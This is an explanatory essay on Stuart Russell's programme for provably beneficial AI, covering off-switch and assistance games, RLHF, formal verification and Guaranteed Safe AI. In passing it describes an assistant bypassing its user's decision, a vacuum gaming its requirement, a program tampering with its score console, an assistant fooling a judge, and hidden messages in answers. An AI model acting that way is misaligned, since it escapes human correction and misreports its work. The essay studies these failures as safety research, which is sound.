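A machine with a perfect model can still have reason to bypass a perfectly rational person who knows less than it does. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, a paper that Russell co-wrote, imagine an assistant with a program for deleting files. The user knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows whether the program suits the old version or the new one. All four combinations are equally likely:

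| | Program for the old version | Program for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user does best to refuse on 1.0 and agree on 2.0, for an average payoff of 1. If the assistant runs old-version programs without asking and asks only about new ones, the average rises to 1.75. A mistake with an old program does little harm. If the assistant could pass on everything it knew, the user could safely make every decision. But Garber and colleagues found that giving the user more information, or allowing limited communication, can make the assistant defer less. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proposes another solution, in which designers give the machine separate utility functions for safety, including one for keeping the switch working.

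### Whose values?

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) includes only one human, so it doesn't cover disagreements among the world's billions of people. Russell told Quanta Magazine in 2015 that machines could lean towards doing nothing where values conflict, though he said this might be difficult. In 2017 he still listed extending CIRL to several people as a research topic.

Eckersley argues in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* that learning from people doesn't remove the conflict. He draws on proofs from population ethics, which compares outcomes that contain different people. If more total well-being is always better, a large enough population whose lives are barely worth living is better than a smaller, very happy one. Maximising average well-being avoids this, but it can favour adding a few tortured people over adding many who are almost as happy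 as everyone else. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius proved that every complete ranking of populations has at least one such troubling consequence. A machine that learns a complete ranking from human choices therefore has the same problem as one whose programmers wrote the ranking down.

Eckersley's remedy is to let the machine treat some outcomes as impossible to rank, or be only partly confident that one is better than another. This fits Russell's second principle, except that some of the uncertainty might never go away. The machine would still need a rule for what to do when it can't decide, and Eckersley considers none of the options ideal, including doing nothing and asking a person.

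### Assistance games in practice

Researchers now usually call CIRL problems *assistance games*. For years they could solve only tiny ones, because the machine has to plan for every goal the person might have. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) introduced an exact method that was exponentially faster and did not require the human to be perfectly rational. Even so, games usually had about ten possible goals or fewer, such as collecting lemons on a small grid.

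*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025), another paper Russell co-wrote, uses a game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. A person builds a house in a version of the block-building video game Minecraft, and an assistant helps without seeing the plan. Both get +1 for each correct change to a block and −1 for each wrong one. A standard reinforcement learning method failed. Most of the assistant's guesses early in training were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing.

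AssistanceZero separates predicting the person's goal from choosing an action. It extends AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that mastered Go and chess by searching through possible sequences of moves. A neural network predicts which block belongs in each place and what the person will do next, and the program uses these predictions to search for a helpful action. The researchers trained it with a simulated person, which they built from recordings of five people playing 18 games. They added some planning so that the simulated person built houses about as fast as real players.

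They compared the result with an assistant that had learned to imitate an expert human helper. The first two columns of numbers come from games with the simulated person, and the ratings come from real players:

| Assistant | Person's building actions | Share of house built by assistant | Helpfulness, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | – | – |
| Imitates a human helper | 241 | 2.9% | 1.7 |
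| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26.0% | 3.1 |
| Human expert | – | – | 4.0 |

Real players also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. When a player broke one or two blocks of a wall that was too high, the assistant removed the other extra blocks. Russell had hoped for this sort of learning from correction. But the game leaves out much of what makes human values difficult. The player has a single, definite plan, and the designers told the program exactly how the reward depends on it, so an error like Carey's could not arise. The experiments measured helpfulness and did not test whether the assistant would let somebody switch it off.

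Large assistance games also remain hard to solve in general. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) identified a class of games in which the human's first informative move can reveal the goal, which makes an exact solution practical. In their block-building example, a robot that uses ordinary IRL and starts out more than two-thirds sure of the wrong shape will build it whatever the human does. A robot that expects people to choose their moves as signals avoids this mistake.

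### How language models learn from people

The companies that build language models took a simpler route, *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). As *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains, people rank several answers to the same prompt, and a second model learns from thousands of rankings to predict which answers people will prefer. The companies then train the language model to produce answers that the second model scores highly, while limiting how far the language model can change. A newer method, direct preference optimisation, skips the second model and trains the language model directly on the rankings.

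Reinforcement learning from human feedback resembles inverse reinforcement learning because it infers a reward from human choices. But the language model then maximises predicted approval as if it were the goal. In his 2017 slides *Provably Beneficial AI*, Russell objected to treating rewards this way, arguing that a reward signal is only a human action that gives information about the true reward. The difference matters when people are easy to fool. A rater can give the highest score to an answer with a hidden mistake, but in an assistance game that answer gets no extra reward, because the reward depends on what the person actually wanted. Laidlaw and colleagues add that rating one answer at a time discourages a model from asking a clarifying question, which helps only later in the conversation.

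Their experiment doesn't show that assistance games beat RLHF, because the imitating assistant had gone through only the stage of training that normally comes before RLHF. The researchers left out RLHF itself because it doesn't suit the game, since a rater would have to judge, for instance, whether a step to the left was more helpful than a step up.

Laidlaw and colleagues also sketched an assistance game for language models. One model plays a user with a hidden task, the assistant talks to it over several turns, and another model judges whether the task is done. The assistant might learn to fool the judge, though the judge would at least be given the task. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) reports experiments close to this plan. Small assistants trained in conversations with simulated users met more of the requirements on a test of 1,024 tasks than the same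 model without this training. They did even better when the reward came from the simulated user instead of a separate judge.

Some researchers avoid guessing the user's goal. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025), Ellis, Myers and colleagues trained a coding assistant to increase what its user can do and to leave important decisions to them. In an 18-person study, participants preferred it to a strong alternative 78% of the time, and it made 38% fewer suggestions.

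## Guarantees, and a new aim for AI research

Russell wanted a proof that a machine designed to learn what people value would serve them. In the 2015 slides he proposed "Provably\* beneficial\* AI" (the asterisks are his) and added "Yes, but how?" When Quanta Magazine asked him that March about the near-identical phrase "provably aligned", he called it "deliberately provocative", because proof and human values seem incompatible. He hoped to prove that a machine would learn most of what people's behaviour reveals about their values, and that a machine with the basics right could not be very harmful. He did not expect a machine to understand every value.

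### What a proof can cover

Proofs are easiest when they concern a program on its own. Russell told Quanta Magazine that it would be relatively easy to prove that DQN, the Atari-playing program, could never change its goal of raising the score. But if DQN had a robot arm, it might tamper with the console that produces the score. A proof would then have to cover what the arm could do to the console, even though the code would be the same.

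Such a proof needs a description of the physical world. Russell's example was air traffic control, where real planes must not collide. His solution was to describe the planes very conservatively, by an envelope of possible movements, so that the theorem holds as long as the real planes stay inside it.

Suppose two planes never fly faster than 250 metres a second, and the control program receives their positions every 10 seconds. Between updates they can approach each other by at most 2 × 250 × 10 = 5,000 metres. If they are more than 5 km apart at one update, they cannot collide before the next, whatever the wind or the pilots do. But if one plane dives at 350 metres a second, the gap can shrink by 6 km and the theorem no longer applies. The designers could allow for speeds of 400 metres a second, but they would then have to keep the planes more than 8 km apart, and the airport would handle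 fewer of them.

"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence", the paper behind the Future of Life Institute's open letter, which Russell wrote with Daniel Dewey and Max Tegmark, gives the general form of such a theorem: if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, the machine's behaviour satisfies requirements ψ. A machine that meets this standard can still do harm if the assumptions are false, as with the diving plane, or if the requirements are wrong. A robot vacuum cleaner required to clean up as much dirt as possible can satisfy that requirement by emptying its container on the floor and cleaning up the same dirt again. No proof can rule out wrong requirements, because there is no formal definition of "beneficial" to compare them with.

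Russell's way around this was to let the machine learn the requirements and to prove that the learning works. His slides call this "probably approximately aligned learning", after a standard type of guarantee in machine learning:

P(error ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ

In words, the error is at most ε with a probability of at least 1 − δ. The designers choose both numbers, and a theorem gives the number of examples the machine needs. The research priorities paper warns that most such theorems cover unrealistically simple settings and require far too many examples even then. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that no number of examples is enough to infer people's wants from their behaviour without assumptions about how the two are related. A proof that people benefit therefore depends on assumptions about people as well as about the physical world.

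### Other ways to keep a machine safe

The slides also list four approaches that don't require the machine to learn human values. One is to seal the system off from the world, though Russell added "But not completely!" A machine that affects nobody is useless, and even a written answer affects the person who reads it. Chace reports Russell's hunch that constraining a superintelligence would not work and that researchers should direct its motivations instead. The research priorities paper still recommends work on containers for AI systems, in case the other problems remain unsolved. It suggests that designing a system and its container together may be easier than building a container that works for any system.

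Another approach is to build a machine that only answers questions. Russell doubted that a superintelligent one could work without an agent inside it to direct its computations. A hard question allows far more lines of reasoning than any machine can follow, so something has to decide which to pursue, and those decisions serve a goal. The software engineer Zac Hatfield-Dodds raises a more practical problem in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. A user can turn the machine into an agent by asking it which action would be best, having it write the answer as commands for a robot, and running this in a loop.

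Russell also considered having one superintelligent system verify the design of the next before anyone switches it on. This helps only if checking decisions of a certain quality is easier than making them. Checking a completed sudoku is faster than solving one, but to check that a chess move is the best one available, a player generally has to be about as good as whoever chose it. Mathematical proofs are more like sudoku, since a small, simple program can check a proof that was very hard to find. So if the system can supply a proof, the verifier doesn't need to be superintelligent.

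The last approach is a formal theory of agents, which would determine whether a machine objectively has a certain goal and whether it can ever violate a certain condition. Russell gave two examples of behavior to check for, a machine modifying its own primary goals and a machine preventing others from modifying them. A designer would want to rule out both, so that only people can change the machine's goals. Such a theory would be a tool for writing proofs and would not by itself make any machine safe.

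### Programs that rewrite themselves

A machine that can modify itself may come to differ from the version that somebody checked. Russell told Quanta Magazine that verifying such a machine runs into a theorem by Alan Turing, which shows that no program can decide for every possible program whether it will eventually stop or run forever. If such a checker existed, somebody could write a program that runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts, so the checker would be wrong. A similar argument rules out a universal checker for harmful behaviour. If a machine can turn itself into any program, nobody can prove that all its possible successors are safe.

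Turing's theorem rules out a general method for deciding whether a program will halt, but it still allows proofs about particular programs. For example, it is easy to prove that a program that only counts down from ten to zero will halt. Engineers have also proved that seL4, the core of an operating system, meets its formal specification. AI designers can likewise choose a program they can prove things about.

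They can also restrict the rewriting by requiring the machine to prove, before it installs a new version of itself, that the new version is safe and will obey the same rule. If the first version is safe, all later ones are too. But the machine must then reject any safe improvement that it can't prove safe. The research priorities paper identifies a further obstacle, based on Gödel's incompleteness theorems. A sufficiently powerful consistent formal system can't prove its own consistency, so a machine has no straightforward way to prove that a successor with the same style of reasoning will reason correctly. In 2015 it was unclear whether anyone could overcome this obstacle.

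For today's language models, size is a more immediate problem than undecidability. A model calculates each word in a fixed number of steps, so the calculation always finishes. But Hatfield-Dodds points out that even a very small model contains a few billion numbers, far more than verification tools can usefully handle.

### Guaranteed safe AI

In 2024 Russell was one of the authors of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a paper led by the programmer David Dalrymple that extends the air-traffic idea to advanced AI. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by another of its authors, describes the design. It has three parts:

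- The *world model* describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings.
- The *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable.
- The *verifier* checks a proof that the system meets the specification, according to the world model.

In the plane example, the speed limit is part of the world model and the ban on collisions is the specification. The AI system can't act until its proposals pass the verifier. A monitor also compares events with the world model. If a plane exceeds 250 metres a second, the monitor hands control to a simpler backup system. The verifier can leave the AI system's long-term plans unchecked, as long as it proves that after the next few steps the backup could still keep the planes safe.

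The same design could reduce the weakness Russell saw in sealing a machine off. If the machine has to prove that its answer is both correct and the only correct one, it can only give that answer or withhold it, so it can't hide a message in its choice of words.

This promises less than "provably beneficial", because designers would specify only which states of the world the system must avoid, not everything people want. Critics still think it promises too much. Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the physical world. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers used formal verification to show that the lander's software would not fail because of its own bugs, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes only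 about 20% of the risk to software.

Dickson's harder case is a machine that makes DNA. He argues that proving a new sequence harmless would require simulating a human body for years, whereas a leading simulation in 2022 covered a single minimal cell for 20 minutes. A commenter replied that advocates of the approach had proposed something narrower, such as a machine that provably cannot make certain known pathogens.

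*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* replies more generally that a world model doesn't have to be exact. It must allow for everything that could happen, but it may also allow for things that could not. The speed limit for the planes works this way, as it holds without any prediction of where they will fly. Critics were not persuaded. One commenter, who had been offered co-authorship of the paper, called the approach "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration. Another asked what such a model of human psychology would look like.

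Nobody has a good answer to that last question. Physics limits how fast a plane can fly, but no comparable limit is known for how people might react to a persuasive message. If the world model included every possible reaction, the machine would not be allowed to say anything. The approach therefore suits a power grid much better than a chatbot, and its defenders accept that it doesn't fit every problem.

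Learning might save some of the work of building world models. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn models that other programs can check, and cites existing methods for measuring how far a simplified model differs from the original. But Yu (2026) concludes in *Towards Safe World Models*, a review of 163 works, that accurate prediction is not enough. Errors can also enter through the system's memory, planning or feedback and lead to unsafe decisions.

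So far, the clearest successes have been in software. In *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes a neural network that learned to add. An automated tool extracted its method as ordinary code, and his team proved that the code adds any numbers correctly, including ones outside the training examples. Tegmark calls this a toy example. HACMS, an older American military research programme, tested verified software in real vehicles, including a manned helicopter. Verified components such as seL4 withstood sustained attacks by testers.

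The British government's research funding agency ARIA has put £59 million into a more ambitious attempt, which Dalrymple originally directed. Ammann's May 2026 plan for the programme, *Safeguarded AI*, says it set out to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. This was meant to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that checks its proposals. ARIA then dropped its plan to train specialised AI systems because Dalrymple expected ordinary models to acquire many of the necessary skills soon anyway, according to its *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page says the agency also cancelled the second phase of its work on physical systems and now concentrates on cybersecurity. Dalrymple's leading candidate for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall.

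Ammann, who now directs the programme, considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before. The programme runs until the end of 2027, and as of May 2026 its main demonstrations had not yet taken place. Better AI has made it more realistic to produce proofs on a large scale, but Ammann notes that the result then depends increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people still have to check carefully.

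### Fusion, bridges and Asilomar

Russell wanted AI researchers to treat safety as part of their job. According to Chace, he said in the Cambridge lecture that civil engineers don't divide into those who build bridges and those who make sure they stay up, and that fusion research has no separate group that studies containment. Russell had used the fusion comparison the previous year, when, according to CSER's *Stuart Russell argues for a new approach to AI risk* (2014), he called for the field to change its goal from pure intelligence to intelligence provably aligned with human values. "It isn't 'Ethics of AI', it's common sense!" he wrote in the slides.

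The comparisons explain what Russell wanted better than how to achieve it. A fusion reactor that can't contain its fuel produces no power, so its builders have to solve containment before they can sell anything, but an AI system with the wrong objective can still be useful and profitable. Bridges are a closer match, because a badly designed bridge may stand for years. But besides following professional habit, bridge builders must obey building codes and may have to pay if the bridge falls down.

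Russell anticipates several objections in his slides. The slide headed "It's too late to stop it" has no text under the title, but his answer to "You're just Luddites!!" also covers that objection. He wanted to let AI research continue by making sure that the results were beneficial, not to stop it. The research priorities paper also rejects the label "anti-AI".

Russell answered the claim that nobody can control research by citing the 1975 Asilomar meeting, where biologists agreed to limit their own experiments with recombinant DNA (genetic material combined from different sources). His slide also cites an American ban on modifying the human germline (making genetic changes that children would inherit) and federal oversight of synthetic biology, so even in his account, regulation backed up the scientists' self-restraint.

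Asilomar shows that researchers can hold back in a promising field, but the biologists had advantages that AI researchers lack. Many of them depended on public money, and in 1976 the US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines that bound the laboratories it funded. Private companies now build the most capable AI systems, in the arms race that Russell described. Biologists could also sort many experiments by risk before doing them, while developers often discover what a general-purpose AI model can do only after training it. Even in biology, control was incomplete. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited as embryos.

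### What became of the call

Much of what Russell asked for happened in some form, though no evidence links it to the Cambridge lecture. The research priorities paper grew out of the earlier Puerto Rico conference, and *AI Magazine* published it later in 2015. It divides the work into four problems: proving that a system meets its requirements, choosing the right requirements, keeping out attackers, and letting people correct a system that is already running. In 2016 Russell co-founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, which later developed assistance games. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), an international research agenda, includes a section on "guaranteed safety by design".

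It is less clear that the field has changed its aim. A dedicated safety centre is useful, but it is also the kind of separate group that Russell said fusion research doesn't have. A better sign came in autumn 2026, when OpenAI scrapped a model it had planned to release as GPT-6.1 Astra, because tests showed it was deceptive and otherwise misaligned. "I think it's about time," Russell said in The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*.

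Russell has become more pessimistic. In *Stuart Russell on AI Safety ... "I don't know"*, Chambers (2024) quotes him asking at a Paris event how anyone can stop an AI system from doing something without knowing how it does it, and answering "I don't know." In June 2026 he warned that humanity was losing control of AI, according to the German news report *KI-Experte Russell warnt vor Auslöschung der Menschheit* (2026).

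Russell also regrets having introduced the term "alignment" in 2014, according to InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), a Ukrainian account of his interview with The Information. People take it to mean machines that know exactly what humans want, which he considers unattainable. His view has changed less than this suggests, since in 2015 he already expected "bits and pieces left in the corners" that a machine would not understand.

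His view of who should act has changed more. In 2014 he dismissed regulation of basic research as misguided, and his 2015 slides end with a call to change "the way the field defines itself". By October 2026 he wanted governments to certify AI models before release, as they do with passenger aircraft. These positions are compatible because certification applies to products, not basic research. He also criticised a proposal by Anthropic's leaders to slow AI development, so he still isn't asking researchers to stop.

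Certification would not necessarily require a mathematical proof, since aircraft qualify largely through long testing. Tegmark wants a stricter rule, arguing in *Provably Safe AI* that artificial general intelligence should be illegal without at least a numerical limit on its risk, much as drug makers must supply one for a new medicine. Existing law is weaker than both proposals. The law firm Morrison Foerster reports in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) that Illinois is the first US state to require annual independent audits of large AI developers, starting in 2028. A yearly audit of a company is a much weaker check than requiring a certificate for each model before its release.
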